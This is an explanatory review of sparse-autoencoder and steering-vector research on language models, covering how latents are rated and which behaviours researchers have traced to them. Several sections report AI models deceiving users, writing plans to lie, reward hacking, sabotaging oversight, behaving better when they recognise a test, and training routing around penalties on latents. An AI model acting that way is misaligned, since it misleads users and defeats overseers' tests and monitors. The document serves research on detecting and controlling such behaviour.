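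The latent also doesn't correspond to any single neuron. Its direction has weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The case for this one latent is strong, but Bricken and colleagues say they picked it, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as text), because these were easy to analyse. For most latents, such as one for text about fantasy games, nobody can write a simple program to check the label.

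### Rating a sample by hand

One of the paper's authors therefore rated a random sample, without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. He wrote an interpretation of each and scored it on a 14-point rubric:

- up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well it fitted the output tokens that the unit made more likely (with a consolation point if the ill-fitting ones had clearly smaller effects)
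- up to 3 for how specific it was

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only their strongest examples. To avoid being misled in this way, one rater separately scored 412 bands of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median band of a latent scored 12.

The gap is large, but it comes from a single rater on the team that built the dictionary, and from a very small model. The analysis also left out 460 latents, 11% of the dictionary, which fired on fewer than one in a million examples or not at all. In 2024 Anthropic reported interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-size commercial model, so they aren't limited to one-layer models. The low rating for neurons is more contested.

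### Latents against other directions

The other group, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. (The conference version of 2024 lists Robert Huben as first author.) They compared latents with four alternatives:

- the raw coordinates of the residual stream
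- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are as far as possible from a bell curve

For each method, 150 units were scored automatically by how well a written description of each unit predicted its activations. Latents did much better than the other methods in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but by layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The raw coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected in a space without a privileged basis.

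Scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect prediction. A latent described as "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

Cunningham and colleagues added a causal test on indirect objects. The model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". They first ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents' strengths. Then they ran the original sentence and replaced the residual-stream vector x at each token with

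x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)vⱼ

where cⱼ is latent j's strength on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its strength on the Vanessa sentence, and vⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only a chosen subset of latents. If that subset carries the name, the model's predictions should move towards those for the Vanessa sentence.

The researchers could get equally close to those predictions by swapping fewer latents than PCA directions, and with smaller changes to the residual stream. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity. However, the sparser dictionaries could not get as close no matter how many latents the researchers swapped, because their reconstructions were less accurate. The experiment also covers only one narrow task.

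### How a language model scores a description

Both groups used automated interpretability, in which language models write and score descriptions of the latents. The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to neurons.

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record the unit's strength on every token.
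2. Give a second model, the explainer, some passages on which the unit fires, with the strengths marked. It writes a short description.
3. Give a third model, the simulator, the description and some new passages without the strengths. It predicts the strength on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the score.

Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 five of a latent's top 20 passages, then had GPT-3.5 simulate the latent on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones.

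Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these top-scoring descriptions against new sentences. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the test cases that fitted its description, and only half of the cases it fired on fitted the description.

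Descriptions with errors this large can still score highly because the scoring uses so few passages. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If 1% of passages contain "2001", that happens about 5% of the time, so the wrong description usually gets a perfect score.

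*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaces simulation with simpler tasks. In *detection*, the scoring model is given the description and a passage, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the latent. Half of the test passages don't activate the latent, so false positives affect the score. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 latents, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

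With these tests, Paulo and colleagues confirmed the main result of 2023 on much larger models. Latents scored well above neurons, even when only the most active neurons on each token were counted. Latents' scores were lower in the first few layers and then stayed level. This makes it less likely that latents in late layers are generally hard to describe, though it doesn't directly contradict the Pythia-70M result, in which latents' advantage over other methods faded with depth.

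The descriptions are still far from perfect. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those of Paulo and colleagues. Random guessing would score 0.5 on a balanced test.

Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 latents from each of two models, changing one step of the procedure at a time. When they changed only the random draw of activating passages, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten no more than chance would predict, and the same was true of simulation scores. Fuzzing scores, which had agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, changed a good deal when the researchers only reworded the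 descriptions.

Average scores were more stable. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, so a large difference between populations, such as latents and neurons, can probably be trusted. A small difference between two kinds of autoencoder is not reliable, because van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure explained more of the variation than the autoencoder's design did on every measure they tried.

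### Weak activations

Consider an invented latent that looks like a chess detector, tested on a text with 320 tokens about chess.

| Strength | Tokens on which the latent fires | Of those, tokens about chess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or more | 20 | 20 |
| 3 to 6 | 80 | 72 |
| Below 3 | 400 | 100 |
| All | 500 | 192 |

Only 192 of this latent's 500 activations (38%) are about chess, although somebody who reads the top 20 examples will conclude that all of them are. This share is the latent's precision, which Bricken and colleagues call specificity. Its recall, the share of chess tokens on which it fires (their sensitivity), is 192/320, or 60%. If we ignore activations with strengths below 3, precision rises to 92% but recall drops to 29%.

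Labeling a latent "chess" implies that both its precision and its recall are high. Either measure alone is easy to inflate. A latent that fires only on a single chess token has perfect precision, and one that fires on every token has perfect recall.

One reply is that weak activations matter less because they change the model's output less. Bricken and colleagues can show this fairly rigorously for a one-layer model, but they have only heuristic arguments for deeper models. Weak activations can also add up. If the average strengths in the three bands are 8, 4 and 1, chess accounts for 62% of the latent's total activation, which is higher than 38% but much lower than one would expect from the top 20.

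Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations might be mixed because the latent's direction is slightly off, which would let in interference from unrelated features. Apparent errors can also come from the program used to check a latent. The activations of their DNA latent often didn't match the program's labels, but in nearly all the mismatches they examined, the latent was right. The program had missed sequences containing a space, such as "TGG AGT".

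The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples are concise and good at ruling out passages where the latent is inactive, but do badly on its weaker activations. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activations cover more, but may be too broad to be informative.

Low recall is harder to notice, because examples of a latent firing don't show where it should have fired but didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling a latent's activating examples, then counted how often the latent fired on them. They didn't give the language model a description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't cause a miss.

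In a test of a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human raters compared the passages that had failed to activate a latent with the real examples and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for real activating text.

Those 82 latents are only 6% of the group, which is somewhat reassuring. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that fired rarely or stopped firing on shortened text, which removed 79% of their sample. The remaining latents are probably simpler than average. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven autoencoder designs they tested. Feature absorption would have this effect, since narrower latents take over some of a general latent's cases.

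### What a latent does to the output

A description of when a latent fires may be little help in predicting its effect. One of Cunningham and colleagues' latents fires on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token. In this case, the input and the effect are easy to guess from each other. But Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A poor detection score therefore doesn't show that a latent is uninterpretable.

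Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights to separate what makes a latent fire from what it does to the model's output. A latent reads from the residual stream through its encoder row and writes back along its decoder direction. The dot product of the encoder row with each token's embedding (the vector that enters the model for that token) shows which input tokens push the latent to fire. Multiplying the decoder direction by the model's output matrix shows which next tokens the latent promotes. Neither calculation needs any text or a second language model.

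Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B pass these tests on the output side. That fraction depends heavily on the thresholds, which they set so that half the latents in one reference layer would pass each test. A meaningful latent could also fail if it represents something diffuse, such as a formal tone.

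In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices for input and output tokens, many latents in the early layers line up with input tokens and almost none with output tokens. By the last layer, more than half line up with output tokens.

Liu and Deng then removed semantic latents one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the token identified from the weights. They compared each latent with a non-semantic one of matched size that fired at the same position. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test. Huang and colleagues had found little or no causal effect of this kind when they intervened on GPT-2 XL's neurons, though they used a different test.

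Some latents mainly affect attention. In an attention block, each position produces a query and a key, and how well one position's query matches another's key helps determine how much the first attends to the second. Liu and Deng used the next layer's weights to identify latents predicted to strongly affect queries or keys. In each test, removing a latent with a strong predicted effect on queries changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent. Such a latent may have a specific function in the model without representing any word or topic.

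All of these removals used the prompt that activates each latent most strongly, so the results are little evidence of what the latents do when they are only weakly active.

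## Which high-level behaviours have been traced to latents?

A latent that fires on text about lying may have nothing to do with whether the model lies. A model needs the concept just to follow a detective story or answer a question about perjury. To trace a behaviour to a latent, researchers therefore need more than a convincing label. Three tests together would make a strong case:

- **Activation.** The latent fires when the model itself produces the behaviour, and is mostly inactive otherwise.
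- **Steering.** Raising the latent's strength makes the behaviour more common, and lowering it makes the behaviour rarer.
- **Removal.** Taking away the latent's contribution stops the behaviour in a model that already shows it, without wider damage.

A latent can pass the activation test without causing the behaviour. For example, a latent for apologetic phrases would fire whenever a model politely refuses a request, even if another part of the network caused the refusal. Steering shows that a direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it some other way. Removal is the hardest test to pass cleanly, because damaging a model enough that it outputs gibberish will also stop flattery or any other behaviour.

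### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for latents of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

The best-known latent in "Scaling Monosemanticity" fires on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the researchers gave Claude the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, this latent had the highest average activation every time. It also fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

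When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent fixed at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent affects the model's output in the way its label suggests. But the label names a topic, and talking about a bridge is very different from behaviours such as sycophancy or deception.

One latent appears to represent errors in code as an abstract concept. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to a high value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the output that the code would have produced without the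 bug. With a slightly different prompt, Claude rewrote the code correctly, though this result was sensitive to the prompt's details. They suspect that many other latents represent different kinds of error.

The evidence about sycophancy is thinner. One latent activates on fawning praise, such as courtiers flattering an emperor. Setting the latent to five times its maximum activation made Claude heap praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". This shows that the direction can produce flattery, but not that the latent is active when Claude flatters a user without this intervention. Fawning dialogue in a film script may also differ from a chatbot agreeing with a bad business plan.

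When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for secrecy at five times its maximum activation, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user in a scratchpad meant for its reasoning. In another experiment, they asked Claude to forget a word. Without any steering, Claude claimed to have done so, which was false because a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping it at twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

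The forgotten-word example is closer to a real case of deception, but it is a single prompt. It also doesn't show what caused the false claim. Raising the activations of the two latents corrected the claim, so at most they counteract whatever produced it.

Templeton and colleagues expected to find latents for flattery, betrayal and killer robots, since all of these are common in training text. They wrote that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety. They also distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. For example, latents for destructive AI became active when they asked Claude about itself, but Claude may have used those latents only to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

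The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents before it included one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. If a search finds no latent for some rare form of deception, the dictionary may just be too small.

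### Starting from a misbehaving model

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a concept and looked for a matching latent. A year later, a team at OpenAI started with models that behaved badly and looked for latents that had changed.

The behaviour was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

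Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Models fine-tuned on correct answers showed nothing similar. The researchers scored each model by the share of its answers to 44 open-ended prompts that a GPT-4o grader judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

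They then trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has had no chat training. They chose the base model because they suspected that the important representations form early. The search for relevant latents went as follows:

1. Run the original model and a fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts. For each latent, average its strength across all tokens, leaving out the developer's standing instructions.
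2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, average these differences over nine misaligned models, and keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
3. Add each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o and keep the 40 latents that cause the most misalignment.
4. Try a range of steering strengths for each of the 40, from 5% to 75% of the typical length of an activation vector. Use the highest strength at which at most 10% of the answers are incoherent.
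5. Test whether subtracting the directions makes the misaligned models behave better, and read the documents that activate the best latents.

This process yielded ten latents, numbered by their rank in step 2. Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment.

### The toxic persona latent

In web text, latent #10 fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. A randomly chosen prompt of this kind activates the latent more strongly than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than a jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore call it the toxic persona latent.

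Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. Sarcastic advice resembles malicious advice in that both recommend things nobody should do.

Based on these latents, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give it, because that is an easy way to predict the training answers. Those characters also have other bad habits, so the model becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. Consistent with this account, the written reasoning of some misaligned versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini included references to playing a "bad boy persona".

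The evidence from activation is strong. Across the fine-tuned models that the researchers examined, the rise in latent #10's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is partly because they selected latents whose activation had risen in misaligned models. Experiments that varied the share of bad data are a fairer test. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code or bad health advice, latent #10's activation had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score had become positive by 25% bad data for health advice and by 75% for code.

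Latent #10 was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. This model scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation too, but it did worse on separate tests of deception and sabotage of oversight.

Adding the direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports that steering could almost completely suppress misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also says steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", since at strengths high enough to cause misalignment, answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off abruptly.

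Subtracting a direction also gives weaker evidence than removing it. Suppose the toxic persona direction contributes 2 units to the residual stream at some token, and the researcher subtracts 5. The stream now has −3 units along that direction, a value the model may rarely or never produce by itself. If the misalignment disappears, the latent may have been causing it, or the large push the other way may have overridden the real cause. Setting the contribution to zero would distinguish these possibilities better.

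Misaligned models also differ in ways that latent #10 alone can't explain. Steering with it produces more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for satire does produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no mixture matched the effect of any single latent. "Emergent misalignment" probably names a family of behaviours, with several latents contributing different amounts in different models.

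One latent seems to represent deception. Wang and colleagues compared the reward-hacking model with the original and found a latent that fires on conversations in which one character deceives another. Steering with it made GPT-4o more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, while steering with the toxic persona latent did not. The researchers call this part of the work preliminary, but it bears more directly on the model's own behaviour than the work on Claude's secrecy latent, because they found the latent by comparing models and scored the results on a set of test questions.

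The researchers acknowledge that conditions were favourable. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could spot it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the relevant latents were likely to stand out. They contrast this with audits that must uncover unknown problems, citing 2025 work by Marks and colleagues. One of their experiments came closer to such an audit. They ranked latents by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone reading the list might well have noticed them, but testing their effects still required knowing which behaviour to measure.

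### The assistant persona latent

Fine-tuning raises some latents and lowers others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents that had fallen most and tested adding each one back. Many of the latents that best suppressed misalignment fire on advice, explanations or the start of an answer.

The latent whose activation fell most was also the best at reducing misalignment. Adding its direction back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. The other latents that reduced misalignment all made the models less coherent. It is the most active latent in the dictionary on the token that completes the marker opening each assistant reply. In web text, it fires on instructional writing that reads somewhat like ChatGPT. The researchers call it the assistant persona latent.

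Templeton and colleagues, at a different laboratory and with a different dictionary, had found a similar latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was related to dialogue and assistants and was active on a wide range of chat prompts. Clamping it to a large negative value made Claude drop its usual manner and answer more like a human.

The OpenAI latent restores good behaviour, but removing it doesn't seem to be enough to cause bad behaviour. Many of the latents that best re-aligned the models did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when subtracted. Steering with the toxic persona latent could both cause misalignment and reverse it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

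Alternatively, adding the assistant direction may push every answer towards one bland style, which leaves little room for malice. Answers steered towards it were clear, neutral and practical, while answers steered away from it were whimsical and abstract. The incoherence score is a fairly narrow check for side effects, since a model could, for example, lose much of its ability to write fiction and still get a perfect score.

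### One latent behind two behaviours

The latents that change most after fine-tuning aren't always the ones that matter. Templeton and colleagues found a similar gap within a single prompt, between how active a latent was and how much it affected the answer. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Claude had to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, and then to Sacramento. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, but it was among the five whose removal most affected the answer.

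Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore selected latents by their estimated effect on the model's output. They took one misaligned model, collected aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, and asked which latents made the misaligned answers more likely. Testing two million latents one at a time would have cost too much, so they used an approximation called attribution. For a latent with direction d, its attribution at one token of the prompt is

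δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at that token, and ā is the average activation vector over many prompts. The gradient g gives the rate at which the model's loss on the answer changes as each entry of a changes.

Suppose g · d is −0.2, so moving one unit along the latent's direction lowers the loss on a malicious answer by about 0.2. If the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, δ is 0.6, so returning the activation to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the malicious answer less likely. A latent with g · d of −1 could have a much larger effect, but if its activation is exactly average, its δ is zero because it did not cause the answer. The estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole change.

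The researchers averaged δ over the tokens of each prompt, subtracted the same quantity for the aligned answer, and averaged the result over the pairs of answers. They used 35 pairs for emergent misalignment and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a form of sycophancy they call undesirable validation. In both cases, the 100 latents with the highest attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 that had changed most between models.

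Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that the same latent, which they call the provocative latent, ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. It fires on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

For sycophancy, this is much better evidence than the fawning-praise latent in Claude, because the model gave the undesirable answers without steering, and the researchers could reduce them by subtracting latents. But the best latent isn't specific to sycophancy, and its top examples don't suggest any connection to it. Perhaps over-the-top endorsements of someone's beliefs and political rants share an emphatic style. If so, the latent may control that style, and a monitor based on it would also flag newspaper columns.

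### Replication in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's search on four open models with publicly available SAEs. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain. This isolates the effect of the harmful answers better than a comparison with the original model, because changes that come merely from training on medical text, for example, should cancel out.

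For each model and domain, the researchers listed the 200 latents that had risen most. Most of these had no obvious connection to misalignment and concerned things like conversation layout. From the descriptions, the researchers picked 25 to 39 promising latents per model, such as ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and used them to steer the well-behaved models. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. For steering, it counts only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

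| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

One in five of the chosen latents caused misalignment. The strongest of these was in Gemma 3 and resembles OpenAI's toxic persona, since it fires on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" mode. Others were of a different type, such as two in Gemma 2, one that produced megalomaniac declarations and one that produced strict rules about how men and women should behave.

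In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same lists of 200. These caused misalignment at an average rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen latents, so disruption from steering in general can't explain the results. The descriptions of latents were useful guides to their effects, but how far a latent had risen did not predict how well it would steer.

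Suppressing misalignment was less predictable. Subtracting the megalomania latent brought Gemma 2's misalignment rate close to 1% in all three domains. But subtracting the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. The fine-tuned models' misalignment presumably came from some other mechanism, so a latent that causes misalignment when steered still has to be tested by removal. Adding back latents whose activation had fallen often worked well. Adding back one related to the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to 2% in the Llama model trained on bad medical advice. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct.

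The scores come from another language model, which judged 30 answers to each of eight questions. Critics have called this evaluation unrealistic and sensitive to its thresholds. The large differences in the table would probably remain with a different judge, but the small ones might not.

A further experiment casts some doubt on using these latents to warn of misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the 1,000 that most activated each of 23 misalignment latents, then fine-tuned the models on those documents. The targeted latent's activation rose in 21 of the 23 cases, but the models didn't become coherently misaligned, and their answers often resembled web pages. Cleaning up the documents and pairing them with suitable questions still caused little misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent a third of the time. Fine-tuning on language-model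 answers about the same themes did cause misalignment, at rates of up to 10%.

Wang and colleagues had seen the reverse in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on some human-written data led to answers that were often incoherent and sometimes misaligned, while the toxic persona latent's activation barely rose. They think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, and they may be right. Still, misaligned answers and a rise in one of these latents can each occur without the other.

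### Training against the latents

If misalignment worked only through a few known latents, developers could prevent it by keeping those latents from becoming more active during fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes blocking selected latents in this way.

It is unclear how long such a block lasts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a result by Ustaomeroglu and Qu in which training got around a penalty on misalignment latents by its second pass over the data. Penalising persona vectors, directions that researchers derive from contrasting examples instead of a dictionary, failed similarly, because training encoded the trait along other directions. The paper's own method removes a set of directions completely, and the misalignment didn't come back on a second pass.

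These results matter for the removal test because a latent may carry a behaviour in a particular model without being essential to it. Further training can lead the model to produce the same answers another way. The paper that removes a whole set of directions suggests that the relevant unit may be a small subspace, and that any one latent captures part of it. It also cites 2026 work arguing that both emergent misalignment and its repair are less robust than earlier reports suggested.

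### Evidence in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its safety tests of a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, includes evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability for the first time. They concern evaluation awareness, or a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its safety results would be misleading.

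Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. According to Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, internal representations related to artificial or test-like situations became active. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

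Evidence from both activation and suppression links some latents to a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because it affects how far anyone can trust a developer's behavioural tests. Suppressing the latents increased misbehaviour, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the model had been behaving better because it recognised the test. The intervention may instead have disturbed the model in ways unrelated to testing. Comparing the effect with that of suppressing unrelated directions by the same amount helps to distinguish these explanations.

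Evidence about concealment is harder to assess. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's methods, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 model. It then used gradient attribution to find the latents that mattered for a given output. Their labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This is stronger evidence than a list of topics, because attribution picks out latents that seem to affect what the model does. But a latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" could still respond to a spy novel as readily as to the model's own attempt to hide something, so the details of each case matter more than the label.

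In its later assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. The model is also significantly more likely than its predecessors to mention being tested. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching closely. Such representations need not be SAE latents, since a probe could also find them.

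## How well does a single direction account for a behaviour?

The usual method of finding a direction for a behaviour without training a dictionary needs two sets of examples, one in which the model shows the trait and one in which it doesn't:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Researchers call v a difference-of-means direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main variants. Activation addition uses one pair of contrasting prompts. Contrastive activation addition averages the difference over many pairs, so random variation between the examples tends to cancel.

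### Confounded contrasts

Subtracting the mean activations of two sets of answers cancels only what doesn't differ systematically between the sets. Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions. Flattery adds 4 units along the first axis, and a cheerful tone adds 5 along the second. If all the answers in one set are flattering, none in the other are, and half of each set is cheerful, the means are (4, 2.5) and (0, 2.5). Their difference is (4, 0), which points along the flattery axis.

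Now suppose that 80% of the flattering answers are cheerful, but only 20% of the frank ones. The means become (4, 4) and (0, 1), and their difference is (4, 3), which is 37 degrees off the flattery axis and has the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). A frank answer in a cheerful tone, at (0, 5), now projects to 3.0, and a flattering answer in a neutral tone, at (4, 0), projects to 3.2. A monitor based on this direction would barely separate the two. Steering by 5 units would add 4 units of flattery and 3 of cheerfulness, and a careless grader might count both as sycophancy. Collecting more examples of the same kind would make the estimate of this direction more precise but would not correct its tilt.

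### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues, from Anthropic's research programme, used differences of means to find directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

1. Write one instruction that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it, and have the model answer questions under each.
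2. Have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that score too low on either.
3. Average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtract one group's mean from the other's.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) describes traits fairly broadly. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, and a hallucinating one makes up details to seem more knowledgeable. The method also compares a model told to flatter with one told not to, so the resulting direction may reflect playing a flatterer on request. Further evidence is needed to show that the same direction is involved when a model flatters someone unprompted.

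Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can detect changes in a model's character caused by fine-tuning. They also proposed steering during training to prevent such changes.

The vectors track some traits more closely than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested vectors for eight traits and found strong linear relationships for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.73 and 0.90. R² was just over 0.5 for sycophancy and only 0.34 for hallucination. The paper attributes the weak result for hallucination to the difficulty of eliciting it consistently.

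Steering can also produce graded effects. *PERSONA* (2026) added different multiples of personality vectors to a model and gave it a standard personality questionnaire. For most traits, the score rose nearly in proportion to the multiple, with correlations above 0.9. The effect of a dependability vector levelled off, perhaps because training had already made the model conscientious. The questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves.

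Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two unit vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

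Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart. This is much closer than two random directions would be in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the part they share may account for the effect. A direction can therefore steer a trait even when most of it is orthogonal to the direction it is compared with.

### What steering costs

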